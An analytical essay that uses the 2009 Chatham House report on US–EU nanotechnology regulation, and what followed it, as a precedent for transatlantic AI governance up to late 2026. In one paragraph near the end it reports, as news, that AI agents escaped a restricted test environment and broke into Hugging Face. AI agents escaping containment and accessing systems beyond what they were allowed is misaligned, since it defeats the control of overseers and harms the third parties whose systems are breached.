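# The 2009 Chatham House report on US–EU nanotechnology regulation as a precedent for AI

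## What the report recommended in September 2009

In September 2009 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published *Securing the Promise of Nanotechnologies* (Breggin, Falkner and colleagues, 2009), a report on how the United States and the European Union regulated nanomaterials. These are materials deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a scale at which their properties can differ from those of the same substance in bulk. The report advised the two sides on how to cooperate before their rules drifted apart, and its seventh and last chapter makes six recommendations to governments. They draw on a comparison of US and EU law and, more visibly, on anonymous interviews with regulators, companies and campaign groups. The chapter indicates roughly how much support each idea had, and it includes some ideas that only a few people backed.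 But it uses terms like "nearly all", "several" and "some" instead of head counts, so it is hard to know whether a dissenting view came from one person or ten.

The report came out on 10 September. Two weeks later the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN), a US research project and one of Chatham House's partners on the report, held a meeting in Washington to discuss it. *PEN Holds Meeting on Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (Bergeson, 2009) listed speakers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission, the Environmental Defense Fund and the American Chemistry Council.

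### Risk assessment before risk management

The report recommended that cooperation start with risk assessment, which means finding out whether and how a material causes harm, and how likely that harm is. Risk management, or deciding what to do about the harm, could follow. The report treated assessment as mostly a scientific job, and nearly all the experts consulted wanted a firmer base for it. Management weighs costs against benefits, so it also involves what a society values and fears. One interviewee said that in risk management "countries usually go their own way". Another thought that the US and the EU each needed their own approach before they could discuss coordinating them.

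Breggin and colleagues concluded that joint work on risk management would probably achieve less, would meet more obstacles and might be premature. They still said the subject would need more attention "in the coming years", because nanomaterials were entering global supply chains and different rules could obstruct trade. They named no date or event that should prompt that work.

### Shared definitions, measurements and tests

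The report's first recommendation was to develop what it called the scientific building blocks of risk assessment, which are agreed definitions, ways of describing a material (its shape, composition or surface chemistry), measurement techniques and safety tests. US and EU agencies held that their existing laws broadly covered nanomaterials, but such laws are hard to apply if nobody agrees on what counts as a nanomaterial, or if the usual toxicity test does not work at that scale. The European Food Safety Authority, for example, had looked at nanoscale silver in food supplements and found too little toxicological data to characterize the hazard.

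The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one of two bodies already at work, had started on nanotechnology in 2005 and published its first standards, on terms such as "nanoparticle" and "nanofibre", in January 2009. International trade law recognizes ISO standards, which gives them weight. Interviewees complained that the process was slow, and civil society groups complained that it was closed to them.

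The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had the wider role through its Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials. Participants were generally pleased with the group's work, while several outsiders found it slow and opaque. Some of this disagreement came from different expectations, since governments had made progress in sharing out testing but not in making their rules more alike. The lack of openness also affected the Chatham House report, which could not assess the OECD's project on research strategies because the OECD had not yet released the work.

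The report recommended more money, political energy, speed and openness at the OECD, but acknowledged that openness would be "a serious challenge" given how the organization works. Falkner, Breggin and colleagues were more pessimistic a year later, writing in *International coordination and cooperation* (2010) that the OECD was unlikely ever to host a global system of governance for nanotechnology.

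### Research money and confidential data

The second recommendation was that both sides spend significantly more on research into environment, health and safety (EHS) risks, and coordinate that spending. The authors did not specify an amount. They acknowledged that there was no evidence of actual harm from nanomaterials then in use, but argued for more research because too little was known about the risks.

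One regulator doubted that much more money was needed, because "99% of nanomaterials are not dangerous". Breggin and colleagues answered that, even if this were true, nobody knew which 1% was toxic. They cited a Rice University calculation about single-walled carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. There are 20 major types, and differences in manufacturing process, length, purification method and surface coating bring the number of possible variants to over 50,000. If the regulator's figure held for nanotubes, about 500 of these variants would be dangerous, and the figure would not help anyone identify them. Many of the variants may never be manufactured, so the calculation shows how many possibilities there are to search through rather than how great the danger is. Still, it supports their advice to fund quick and cheap screening methods, because testing materials one at a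 time is expensive. The 2010 chapter by Falkner and colleagues cites an estimate of $249 million to test 190 nanomaterials already in production, or about $1.3 million each, even under optimistic assumptions about hazards.

Interviewees raised more specific doubts about coordination. Some expected little political interest, since governments prefer to fund national programmes and would struggle to agree on priorities. Others questioned whether even the national programmes were coordinated internally. The authors replied that the benefits of coordination outweighed the costs, but their argument is thin because they estimated neither and did not specify what form coordination should take.

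The report also urged governments to "explore all options" for sharing companies' test results with foreign regulators, either by changing domestic law or by international agreement. Companies submit these results on the understanding that competitors will not see them. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, allowed disclosure to foreign governments under agreements that protect the data, but TSCA, the main US law on industrial chemicals, did not. Sharing would spare companies duplicate tests and let regulators learn from each other. The report found considerable support for reform. The chapter reports no outright opponent, though it notes that fear of exposure to competitors had kept companies out of voluntary reporting schemes.

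### Mandatory reporting

Regulators in 2009 did not know which products contained nanomaterials, and many companies were unsure about their own industries. The best public inventory, kept by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, listed about 1,000 consumer products and relied on unverified information. Britain and the United States had both tried asking companies to volunteer what they knew.

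The British scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008. Defra, the environment ministry, wanted evidence to inform a debate about controls. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted nine submissions by May 2008, including two from academics, and none in the latest quarter. Breggin and colleagues give a total of 12, which they equate with about a third of the companies making nanomaterials in the country. Since some submissions came from universities, the true share of companies was probably lower.

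The American attempt was larger. The Environmental Protection Agency opened its programme in January 2008 and approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By December, 29 companies or associations had sent in existing information on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to help produce new test data, the more demanding part of the programme. The agency then compared the submissions with the nanomaterials it believed were on the market and found that about 90% were missing. Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation* quotes a second figure from the same comparison, that nearly two-thirds of the underlying chemical substances were also missing. The two figures may differ because one substance can come in many nanoscale forms, as nanotubes do.

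EPA nevertheless wrote that the programme "can be considered successful", though it conceded that many of the data gaps remained and said it was considering using its legal powers to fill them. Breggin and colleagues judged the scheme while it still had a year to run, but their verdict was reasonable given how hard the agency had already tried to recruit companies.

The report's fourth recommendation was that governments should strengthen existing mandatory reporting and, "where necessary", create new requirements. The evidence behind it shows that voluntary reporting did not work, but not that mandatory reporting would, because no national register existed yet. France and Canada had only signalled that they intended to move towards mandatory reporting. Companies also cannot report what they do not know, although a legal duty gives them a reason to question their suppliers. The report left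 the main design choices open, including whether a register should list products or applications and whether the public should see it.

A press release from another of the report's partner institutions made stronger recommendations than the chapter. The chapter treats a joint register as a possibility ("were such a market register to be developed") and says that a coordinated effort would help. The press release, Environmental Law Institute's *Global Mandatory Register for Nanomaterials Essential if Environmental, Health and Safety Risks* (2009), called a mandatory system across both jurisdictions essential to managing the risks, and quoted Falkner as saying that it was time to introduce a mandatory market register. Separate moves by Washington and Brussels to tighten their own laws would have satisfied the chapter's recommendations, but hardly those in the press release. The press release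 also made transatlantic coordination on risk management a priority, although the chapter had called it possibly premature. The chapter is the fairer basis for judging the recommendations, since it is the one that sets out the evidence.

### Consumer labelling

Labelling was the only risk-management tool the report examined closely. The US and EU were already diverging on it. The FDA had considered and rejected a general labelling requirement in 2007. In Europe, a draft cosmetics regulation would have required the word "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanomaterial ingredient, and in April 2009 the European Parliament voted 362 to 4 for a non-binding resolution in favour of labelling nanomaterials in consumer products generally.

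Interviewees disagreed sharply about a general label. Industry representatives on both sides of the Atlantic questioned whether it would be useful or legitimate. Some compared it to European labels on genetically modified food, which show that a maker used a certain technology but don't identify a specific risk. Supporters answered that consumers have a right to know and that openness builds trust. According to the report, some shops were likely to agree, as a way of reassuring customers. The underlying question was whether ethical objections to a technology, apart from any evidence of danger, justify requiring a label, and toxicity tests cannot answer it.

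In their fifth recommendation, Breggin and colleagues saw "no overwhelming case" for making harmonized labels a priority, but advised both sides to study how different labels would affect trade. They also recommended including industry and civil society in any attempt at a common standard. A month later, however, the same five people published a briefing paper, *Consumer Labelling of Nanomaterials in the EU and US* (Falkner, Breggin and colleagues, 2009), which ends by saying the time is ripe for the EU and US to lead in creating coordinated approaches to labelling.

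### No treaty for now

The last recommendation was not to pursue a treaty. Interviewees showed little if any interest in one, and the authors thought political effort would do more good in existing forums and domestic law. They acknowledged that a treaty might be needed later, as developing countries entered the industry. In the meantime, they wanted those countries to have more of a say, and the UN Environment Programme and the World Health Organization to build up expertise, because the OECD mainly represented industrialized states.

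This put them at odds with a proposal from Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, three law professors at Arizona State University. Their December 2006 paper, *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, called for a binding agreement. A framework convention sets goals, creates institutions and fixes procedures, but requires few substantive commitments at the start. The parties add those later, in protocols, as the science becomes clearer. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, had little substance until the Montreal Protocol and other additions.

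Abbott and colleagues argued that regulation of nanotechnology had to be flexible, because nobody could foresee the applications. It had to be innovative, because regulators lacked the data to set ordinary exposure limits. It had to be international, because separate national rules would lead to trade disputes like those over genetically modified food. It also had to be official, because informal forums could not issue authoritative statements or respond to an accident, and there would be no time to build an institution after one. They also thought nanotechnology was an easier case than climate change, because there were few established industries to disrupt and no past emissions to assign blame for.

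A shorter version of the article appeared in August 2008 with two replies. Bergeson, in *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology* (2008), found the idea sound but feared that negotiating a convention would divert effort from the OECD and ISO, whose work already formed a loose international framework. Rejeski, in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2008), doubted that the United States would sign anything binding and suggested that an EU–US agreement might come first and then spread through the OECD. Rejeski sat on the Chatham House project's steering committee, and Bergeson commented on earlier versions of the report.

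Breggin and colleagues in effect took Bergeson's side. Their interviews are good evidence that a treaty was not feasible in 2009, but weaker evidence that it was a bad idea, since nearly all the regulators were satisfied with the existing arrangements. The two sides were also closer than they seem. Much of what the convention would have contained at first (national reporting, exchange of information, a scientific advisory committee) resembles what the 2009 report recommended that governments do without one. The two sides disagreed about whether these activities needed a legal basis before an accident happened or could do without one until then.

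### What the ordering predicts

The report did not present its recommendations as forecasts, but they imply several. Agreement on tests and measurements would come sooner and go further than agreement on restrictions or labels. Compulsory reporting would give regulators information that voluntary reporting would still fail to provide. Cooperation would work without a treaty. In the October briefing paper, Falkner and colleagues explicitly predicted that new European labelling rules might open a gap with the United States, with far-reaching consequences for trade.

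In the Environmental Law Institute's press release, Breggin went further, saying that the recommended steps would make it more likely that the two sides "ultimately implement similar risk management approaches". This implies that shared science should come first and then lead to similar rules. If tests converged and rules did not, this claim would fail, though the case for starting with science would still stand. The labelling dispute already gave reason to doubt the claim, because so much of that dispute was about values.

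Two items on the list are also hard to classify as either assessment or management. The report counted definitions as science. A definition in a statute decides which companies have duties, whereas one in a laboratory standard only fixes the meaning of a word, and the draft EU cosmetics regulation already contained its own definition. The report treated mandatory reporting as a way to close a knowledge gap, but it is also a legal burden on companies, and someone has to enact and enforce the requirement. If values and politics are what slow cooperation, legal definitions and reporting duties should have moved more slowly than measurement methods.

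## What happened in nanotechnology regulation after 2009

### European labels and definitions

The European Union moved first, starting with labelling, which was not a priority in the 2009 report. In November 2009, two months after the report, the EU adopted a new Cosmetics Regulation. Since July 2013, companies have had to put "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial in the ingredient list. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017), they must also notify the authorities six months before selling a cosmetic that contains nanomaterials, and supply safety data. Colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need explicit authorization instead. The EU later required similar labels for food and for biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents.

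The United States did not follow, and the FDA's 2014 guidance on cosmetics advises companies on safety without requiring a label. The gap that Falkner and colleagues predicted in October 2009 did open, although it was not hard to foresee because the EU law was already in draft. Europe did not adopt a general label either. In 2012 the Commission decided against nano labels on products without ingredient lists, because they might suggest a danger where nobody had found one.

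Little of this can be credited to the report. In April 2009, five months before it appeared, the European Parliament had already asked the Commission for a definition of nanomaterials, a review of existing laws and a public inventory. EPA had also said it might use its legal powers to collect data. The report may have had some influence, since the Commission had paid for the research behind it and Commission officials had reason to read it. In September 2010, the Belgian presidency of the EU Council called for harmonized compulsory databases, which is close to the report's fourth recommendation. But the Parliament's April resolution explains that call equally well.

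The Commission's 2011 definition of nanomaterials had wider effects than the labels. It covers any material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions, whether or not that size was intended. A revision in 2022 kept the threshold and restricted the definition to solid particles. Both versions are recommendations, which bind companies only where a law adopts them. The Cosmetics Regulation has its own, narrower definition, which covers only materials made on purpose.

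Most of the material covered by the 2011 definition consisted of commodities that had long been in use. In 2012 the European Commission estimated the world market for nanomaterials at about 11 million tonnes a year, mainly carbon black, used in tyres, and synthetic silica, used in products from toothpaste to paper. The debate in 2009 had been about a small number of new and untested substances. The Chatham House report had treated definitions as a scientific matter, but the 2011 definition greatly increased the number of companies that a reporting law might affect.

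### Why the EU rejected a register

Mandatory reporting advanced furthest in individual European countries. France's scheme took effect in January 2013. It requires companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare its identity, quantity and uses, and the professional customers who bought it. Belgium and Denmark set up their own registers, and Norway added nanomaterials to its existing register of chemical products.

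The French scheme is the best evidence that mandatory reporting works. By 2014 it covered 287 substances, whereas Britain's voluntary scheme had attracted only 12 submissions. But even after the first year, many French firms discovered that they were handling nanomaterials, while others that had already reported decided that they were not.

Denmark's experience was worse. Its register covered only consumer products and exempted most of those, yet it cost businesses between €2.9 million and €6.6 million. Companies that reported spent only €46,900 of this, while other firms spent the rest working out that they had nothing to report.

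In 2012, eleven member states asked the European Commission to propose EU legislation on registration or market surveillance of nanomaterials. The Commission considered two kinds of register, one requiring a yearly declaration for each substance, as in France, and the other requiring a declaration for each product or use. It also considered creating an information website, recommending a model register for countries that wanted one, or doing nothing new. In March 2016 it decided against a register and chose the website, the EU Observatory for Nanomaterials, which the European Chemicals Agency opened in 2017.

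| | Observatory | Register by substance | Register by product or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a duty to report | None | 14,720 | About 1.6 million |
| Cost to business, first year | None | €60–145 million | €5.3 billion |
| Cost to business, each later year | None | €3.9 million | €2.5 billion |
| Cost to EU authorities, first year | €800,000 | €700,000 | €1.1 million |
| Cost to EU authorities, each later year | €600,000 | €450,000 | €825,000 |
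| National enforcement, each year | None | €3.3 million | €160 million |

The product register was never practical without large exemptions. The substance register is harder to judge. It would have cost each company roughly €4,000 to €10,000 in the first year, mostly for measuring particles, and about €265 in each later year. The Commission itself thought costs of this size were unlikely to have major effects on markets.

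The Commission argued mainly that a single EU register would bring few benefits. It would record where nanomaterials were, but risk assessment was limited mainly by how little was known about what made some of them toxic. About 60% of the substances reported in France were already registered under REACH. Confidentiality would stop consumers from looking up individual products, and ingredient labels already told them more. The Commission also found no evidence that the French scheme had obstructed trade within the EU, which weakened the case for replacing national registers with a single one.

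Consumer and environmental groups objected in a joint statement, BEUC's *Civil society demands action, not words, on nanotechnology* (2016). They argued that a voluntary platform could not make nanomaterials traceable, and that the Commission was sparing industry the cost of providing information while leaving society with the risks. In *Nanomaterials* (2016), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that workers had a right to know what they were handling, and that one European register would be easier for industry than several national ones.

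The unions had a good point, and the Commission's own scoring supports it. The Commission scored the substance register higher on worker safety than the observatory, because a duty to report makes companies find out whether their staff handle nanomaterials. It expected better safety data sheets to have some of the same effect, but that depended on changes to REACH that it had not yet made. The published assessment is also dated April 2017, a year after the decision, although an internal review board had seen a draft in February 2016.

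The REACH changes came in December 2018. Since January 2020, companies registering a substance have had to identify its nanoforms (the versions that meet the definition of a nanomaterial) and provide safety information that covers them. Before that, a registration could contain a mixture of studies with no indication of which form each one concerned. The new requirement did more for the report's aims than a register would have, because it produces data on hazards as well as on the presence of nanomaterials. But REACH registration starts at one tonne a year per company, and it applies to few of the firms further down the supply chain that France's scheme covers.

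### The American reporting rule

EPA proposed a mandatory rule in April 2015 and issued it in January 2017, eight years after first raising the possibility. It then moved the effective date from May to August 2017. *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report a material's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, uses, exposures and releases, along with any health and safety data. Companies need to supply only what they know or can reasonably find out, without running new tests. They report each material once, whereas French companies report every year. The rule has no minimum volume, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, while the general reporting scheme for chemicals starts at 25,000 pounds.

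The exemptions are wide. Firms with annual sales under $11 million do not have to report, nor do companies that make small quantities for research or handle nanomaterials only as part of finished articles. TSCA does not cover cosmetics, food, drugs or pesticides. Companies need not report materials they have notified to EPA as new chemicals since 2005, or resubmit what they gave to the earlier voluntary programme.

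EPA said it was not defining "nanoscale material", but it had to specify what companies should report. It used the same range as the EU, 1 to 100 nanometres, but added different conditions. The material must have properties that depend on its size, and those properties must be a reason for making it that size. These conditions leave out many commodities, since the European Commission found that for most nanomaterials the tiny particles are a by-product of manufacturing and do not affect the quality of the product.

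The two sides also set their thresholds differently. EPA excludes a material if particles in the range make up less than 1% of its weight, while the European threshold is half of the particles by number. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres wide, all of the same density. Each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one, so the small ones make up half of the particles but only about 0.1% of the weight. The powder is a nanomaterial under the EU definition but is excluded by EPA, so companies would have different duties on each side even if their laboratories agreed on every measurement.

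The rule has produced very few reports. EPA forecast about 285 a year in its 2020 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. In the 2024 edition, it counted 27 between September 2020 and August 2023, or nine a year. Only 37 companies had reported since 2017, whereas the earlier voluntary programme had drawn 29 participants in its first year. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), EPA cut its estimate of the annual paperwork by 39,128 hours, mainly because it had started counting the reports it actually received.

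These numbers do not show whether few companies had anything to report or many failed to report. The comparison with the voluntary programme is also a little unfair, since companies did not have to resubmit information they had already provided. Still, the American rule supports a weaker conclusion than the French one. A legal duty to report produces information if it covers the companies that have that information, and distributors alone submitted 57% of French notifications.

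EPA has learned more from an older rule that requires companies to notify it before making a chemical that is not on its inventory. The agency has identified more than 275 nanomaterials among these notices since 2005. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, it can respond by limiting uses, requiring protective equipment for workers, limiting releases and requiring testing.

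The 2017 nanomaterials rule was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition. In November 2025 EPA moved to merge the rule's paperwork approval into a general one for TSCA. PRIA's *EPA Renews Chemical Safety Reporting Under Toxic Substances Act* (2025) reports that merging this rule and one other scheme added 647 hours a year to the total. EPA had originally expected the nanomaterials rule to take industry 360,000 hours in its first year.

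### Joint science and the trade talks

Cooperation on the scientific building blocks went better, as the report had expected. ISO had published 11 nanotechnology standards by January 2011. International technical work also entered American regulation in modest ways. EPA's 2017 rule, for example, refers companies to ISO documents on measuring the electric charge near a particle's surface and on whether particles stay evenly dispersed in a liquid.

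Governments at the OECD divided up the testing of a set of common nanomaterials and published the results. In 2013 the OECD recommended that its members regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws and test them with OECD methods, adapted where necessary. OECD members accept each other's safety data when laboratories follow the agreed methods, which saves companies from repeating tests. Adapting the methods was slow. In 2017 the European Commission described the OECD as still adjusting old test guidelines and writing new ones, and noted a continuing argument over whether many existing toxicity studies were valid.

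American and European scientists also worked together directly. A workshop in 2011 led to joint "communities of research", in which they compared methods and findings, and another workshop followed in 2019. This met part of the second recommendation. The report also called for the two sides to coordinate their research budgets, which is a much larger commitment than exchanging results.

The best opportunity to go further was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement that the two sides negotiated from 2013 to 2016 but never concluded. In its 2014 position paper on chemicals, the EU ruled out harmonizing the two systems or having each side recognize the other's decisions, because REACH and TSCA were too different. It proposed cooperation on new scientific issues, including nanomaterials, and better exchange of data, which would have helped carry out the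 report's recommendation on confidential test results.

The United States made more progress on nanomaterials policy with Canada than with the EU. The US and Canadian governments set up a Regulatory Cooperation Council in 2011 and, according to EPA, developed consistent principles for overseeing nanomaterials and ways to align their work on new substances. The report had advised against a nanotechnology treaty, and none followed anywhere.

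US and EU test methods have grown more alike, but labels, legal definitions and reporting duties remain as different as before or have diverged further. The recommended steps have so far not made similar risk management more likely, although Breggin had expected them to.

There is less evidence on whether the differences damaged trade. The Commission's finding about the French register concerns trade between EU countries, so it provides little evidence about American exporters. The Commission did conclude that reporting duties are less of a barrier when companies can sell first and report later. By that standard, the cosmetics rules, which require six months' notice before sale, are more likely to hinder trade than the registers.

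### Did uncertainty hold cooperation back?

Falkner and Jaspers, who co-wrote the 2009 report, drew on 68 interviews in *Regulating Nanotechnologies* (2012) to argue that uncertainty both creates demand for international cooperation and hinders it. Regulators often did not know which harms to look for or whether their tests worked. No country could easily answer these questions alone, so countries had a good reason to share the work.

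But the same uncertainty meant that governments could not rely on science to decide whether to wait for evidence or take precautions. They decided based on politics, public attitudes and economic interests, which differ between countries. They were also reluctant to accept the burdens of joint rules for a danger that might turn out to be small. Falkner and Jaspers therefore expected cooperation to grow slowly and in small steps.

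The record fits this description, but so would almost any mixture of cooperation and disagreement. A better test is whether joint rules became easier to agree on as knowledge improved, as they should have if uncertainty was the main obstacle. By 2017 the European Commission was confident that nanomaterials were on average no more toxic than other chemicals, and it used this to argue against new reporting duties. Better knowledge seems to have reduced the demand for rules at least as much as it made them easier to agree on. The test is incomplete, because the Commission also acknowledged that only a few studies had examined long-term effects.

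Pressure from the European Parliament explains the labels better than scientific uncertainty does. The US and the EU faced the same gaps in the science, but only the EU had a parliament insisting on nano-specific rules while its cosmetics and food laws were under revision. Falkner and Jaspers wrote that the Parliament's demands largely drove these changes. The same pressure did not produce a register because the Parliament could amend a bill already before it, but only the Commission could propose the new law that a register required.

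Older differences in chemicals law account for much of the rest. REACH already made companies produce safety data, so the EU could add nanoforms to an existing duty. EPA's reporting rule collected only data companies already had. In the trade talks, these differences also blocked closer alignment on all chemicals, including ones scientists had studied for decades. They do not explain the labels, which came under separate laws on cosmetics and food.

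Fading public concern is harder to assess. When EPA asked nine organizations about its reporting rule in 2020, none commented, and in 2024 two replied but said nothing of substance. Most of these were trade associations, so their silence shows that industry had stopped worrying about the rule, but it is weak evidence about the public. In Europe, campaigners and unions were still fighting for a register in 2016. Loss of interest may help explain why neither side returned to the subject after the trade talks failed, but the main differences between them were in place before then.

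## US–EU cooperation on AI from 2021 to December 2026

### Shared terms and tests, 2021 to 2024

The United States and the EU began their cooperation on AI with definitions, measurements and tests, the same starting point the 2009 report had recommended for nanotechnology. They worked through the Trade and Technology Council, which they created in June 2021. EU commissioners and US cabinet secretaries met there twice a year (Wójtowicz 2025, *Trade and Technology Council’s Future in Question under Trump*).

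The US and EU set out their plan for AI in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). It proposed three expert groups, one on terms, one on standards and tools, and one on tracking risks. The groups would agree on definitions, build a public online collection of methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is, keep a list of known and emerging risks that drew on real incidents, and develop tests that both sides could use. The roadmap divided these tasks into short-term and long-term goals but set no dates.

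The roadmap avoided saying what the law should require. It acknowledged that the two sides might disagree about who should assess risks, whether companies should have a legal duty to manage them, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a summary of a public event on the roadmap, notes that both sides would keep "full autonomy" and that the forum would not produce standards.

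The list of terms made the fastest progress. The experts had defined 65 terms by May 2023, within six months of the roadmap. The second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, followed in April 2024. It added 13 terms and amended 24. The experts had received 34 outside contributions, and 24 of the original terms drew no comments. They took the lack of comments as evidence of an emerging consensus, but silence from so few contributors is weak evidence. They also marked some terms as "pending" because laws and official documents did not yet give them a fixed meaning, and set aside outside comments on those terms. The method therefore worked best for words that were not in legal dispute.

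*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) objected early on to joint definitions. It argued that if officials defined a term like "bias" before legislators did, they might fix its meaning too narrowly and leave out some kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. Legal definitions of nanomaterials had raised the same problem. For at least one term, "training data", the joint list instead took its definition from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

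Standards and tests moved more slowly. In April 2024 the two sides still described carrying out the roadmap as a future task, and called it "essential to minimize divergence as appropriate" between their systems. USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) listed results on standards for charging heavy vehicles, recycling plastics and 3D printing, but no finished AI standard. It also established a link between the US AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced models, under which they agreed to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and future trends.

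The US AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office met in Washington in July 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the three main topics were marking AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and weather modelling. Only content marking had much to do with regulation. The two bodies were new and may have chosen easy subjects first, but they had little time to reach harder ones before the US administration changed.

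### What survived the change of administration

The TTC's sixth meeting, in April 2024, was its last "for the time being", according to Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024). In March 2025 Wójtowicz judged the forum's successes limited and expected it to matter less under President Trump. *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) had already identified the lack of binding agreements as a weakness. The new administration therefore had no binding TTC commitments to repeal or continue.

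The documents survived and contact continued at the highest level, but there is little sign of the joint technical programme. By late 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, was describing talks in the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the European Commission was getting its information about American models directly from the companies.

### The rules in the European Union

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical,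 biological and nuclear incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions. The office is small for the job. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

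In June 2026, EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content, and banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for relations with American developers.

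### The rules in the United States

US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments, but the government can also use older legal powers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, judged that this amounted to licensing in practice.

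The withdrawal showed Europeans how much they depended on decisions in Washington. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit on 17 June that both sides needed to be "strong partners in AI", as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported. She argued that their financial systems were interconnected and that both sides would benefit if people and companies could use the best models safely.

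In September President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

State legislatures have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A comparable Illinois law starts at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports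 that it will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These state laws resemble the AI Act more than federal policy does. They use many of the same tools, such as written safety plans and reporting duties, but the EU's penalties are far larger, and only the EU covers so many uses of AI in a single law.

### Disputes and talks in 2026

Most of the open conflict over digital rules concerned other EU laws. In June the European Parliament approved a trade deal with the United States by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) noted in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the deal left open whether the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms, would survive American pressure. A month later US lawmakers asked Trump to open a trade investigation into both laws, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech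 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act attracted similar complaints. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Nagrath (2026) argued that the law falls disproportionately on American firms because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe. Nagrath wanted the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with the United States. The unequal burden gives the US government a reason to treat the Act as a trade issue, but it does not show that the rules are unfair, since a law on advanced models will mostly affect the companies that make them.

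In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping a restricted test environment. The break-in made the AI Act more urgent for Brussels. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) summarized New York Times reporting that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left the Commission's powers over the breach unclear.

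In September a Commission spokesman nevertheless warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The EU also wanted an international arrangement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible oversight body. The US government opposed international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and Trump called the idea that AI threatened human existence a "hoax".

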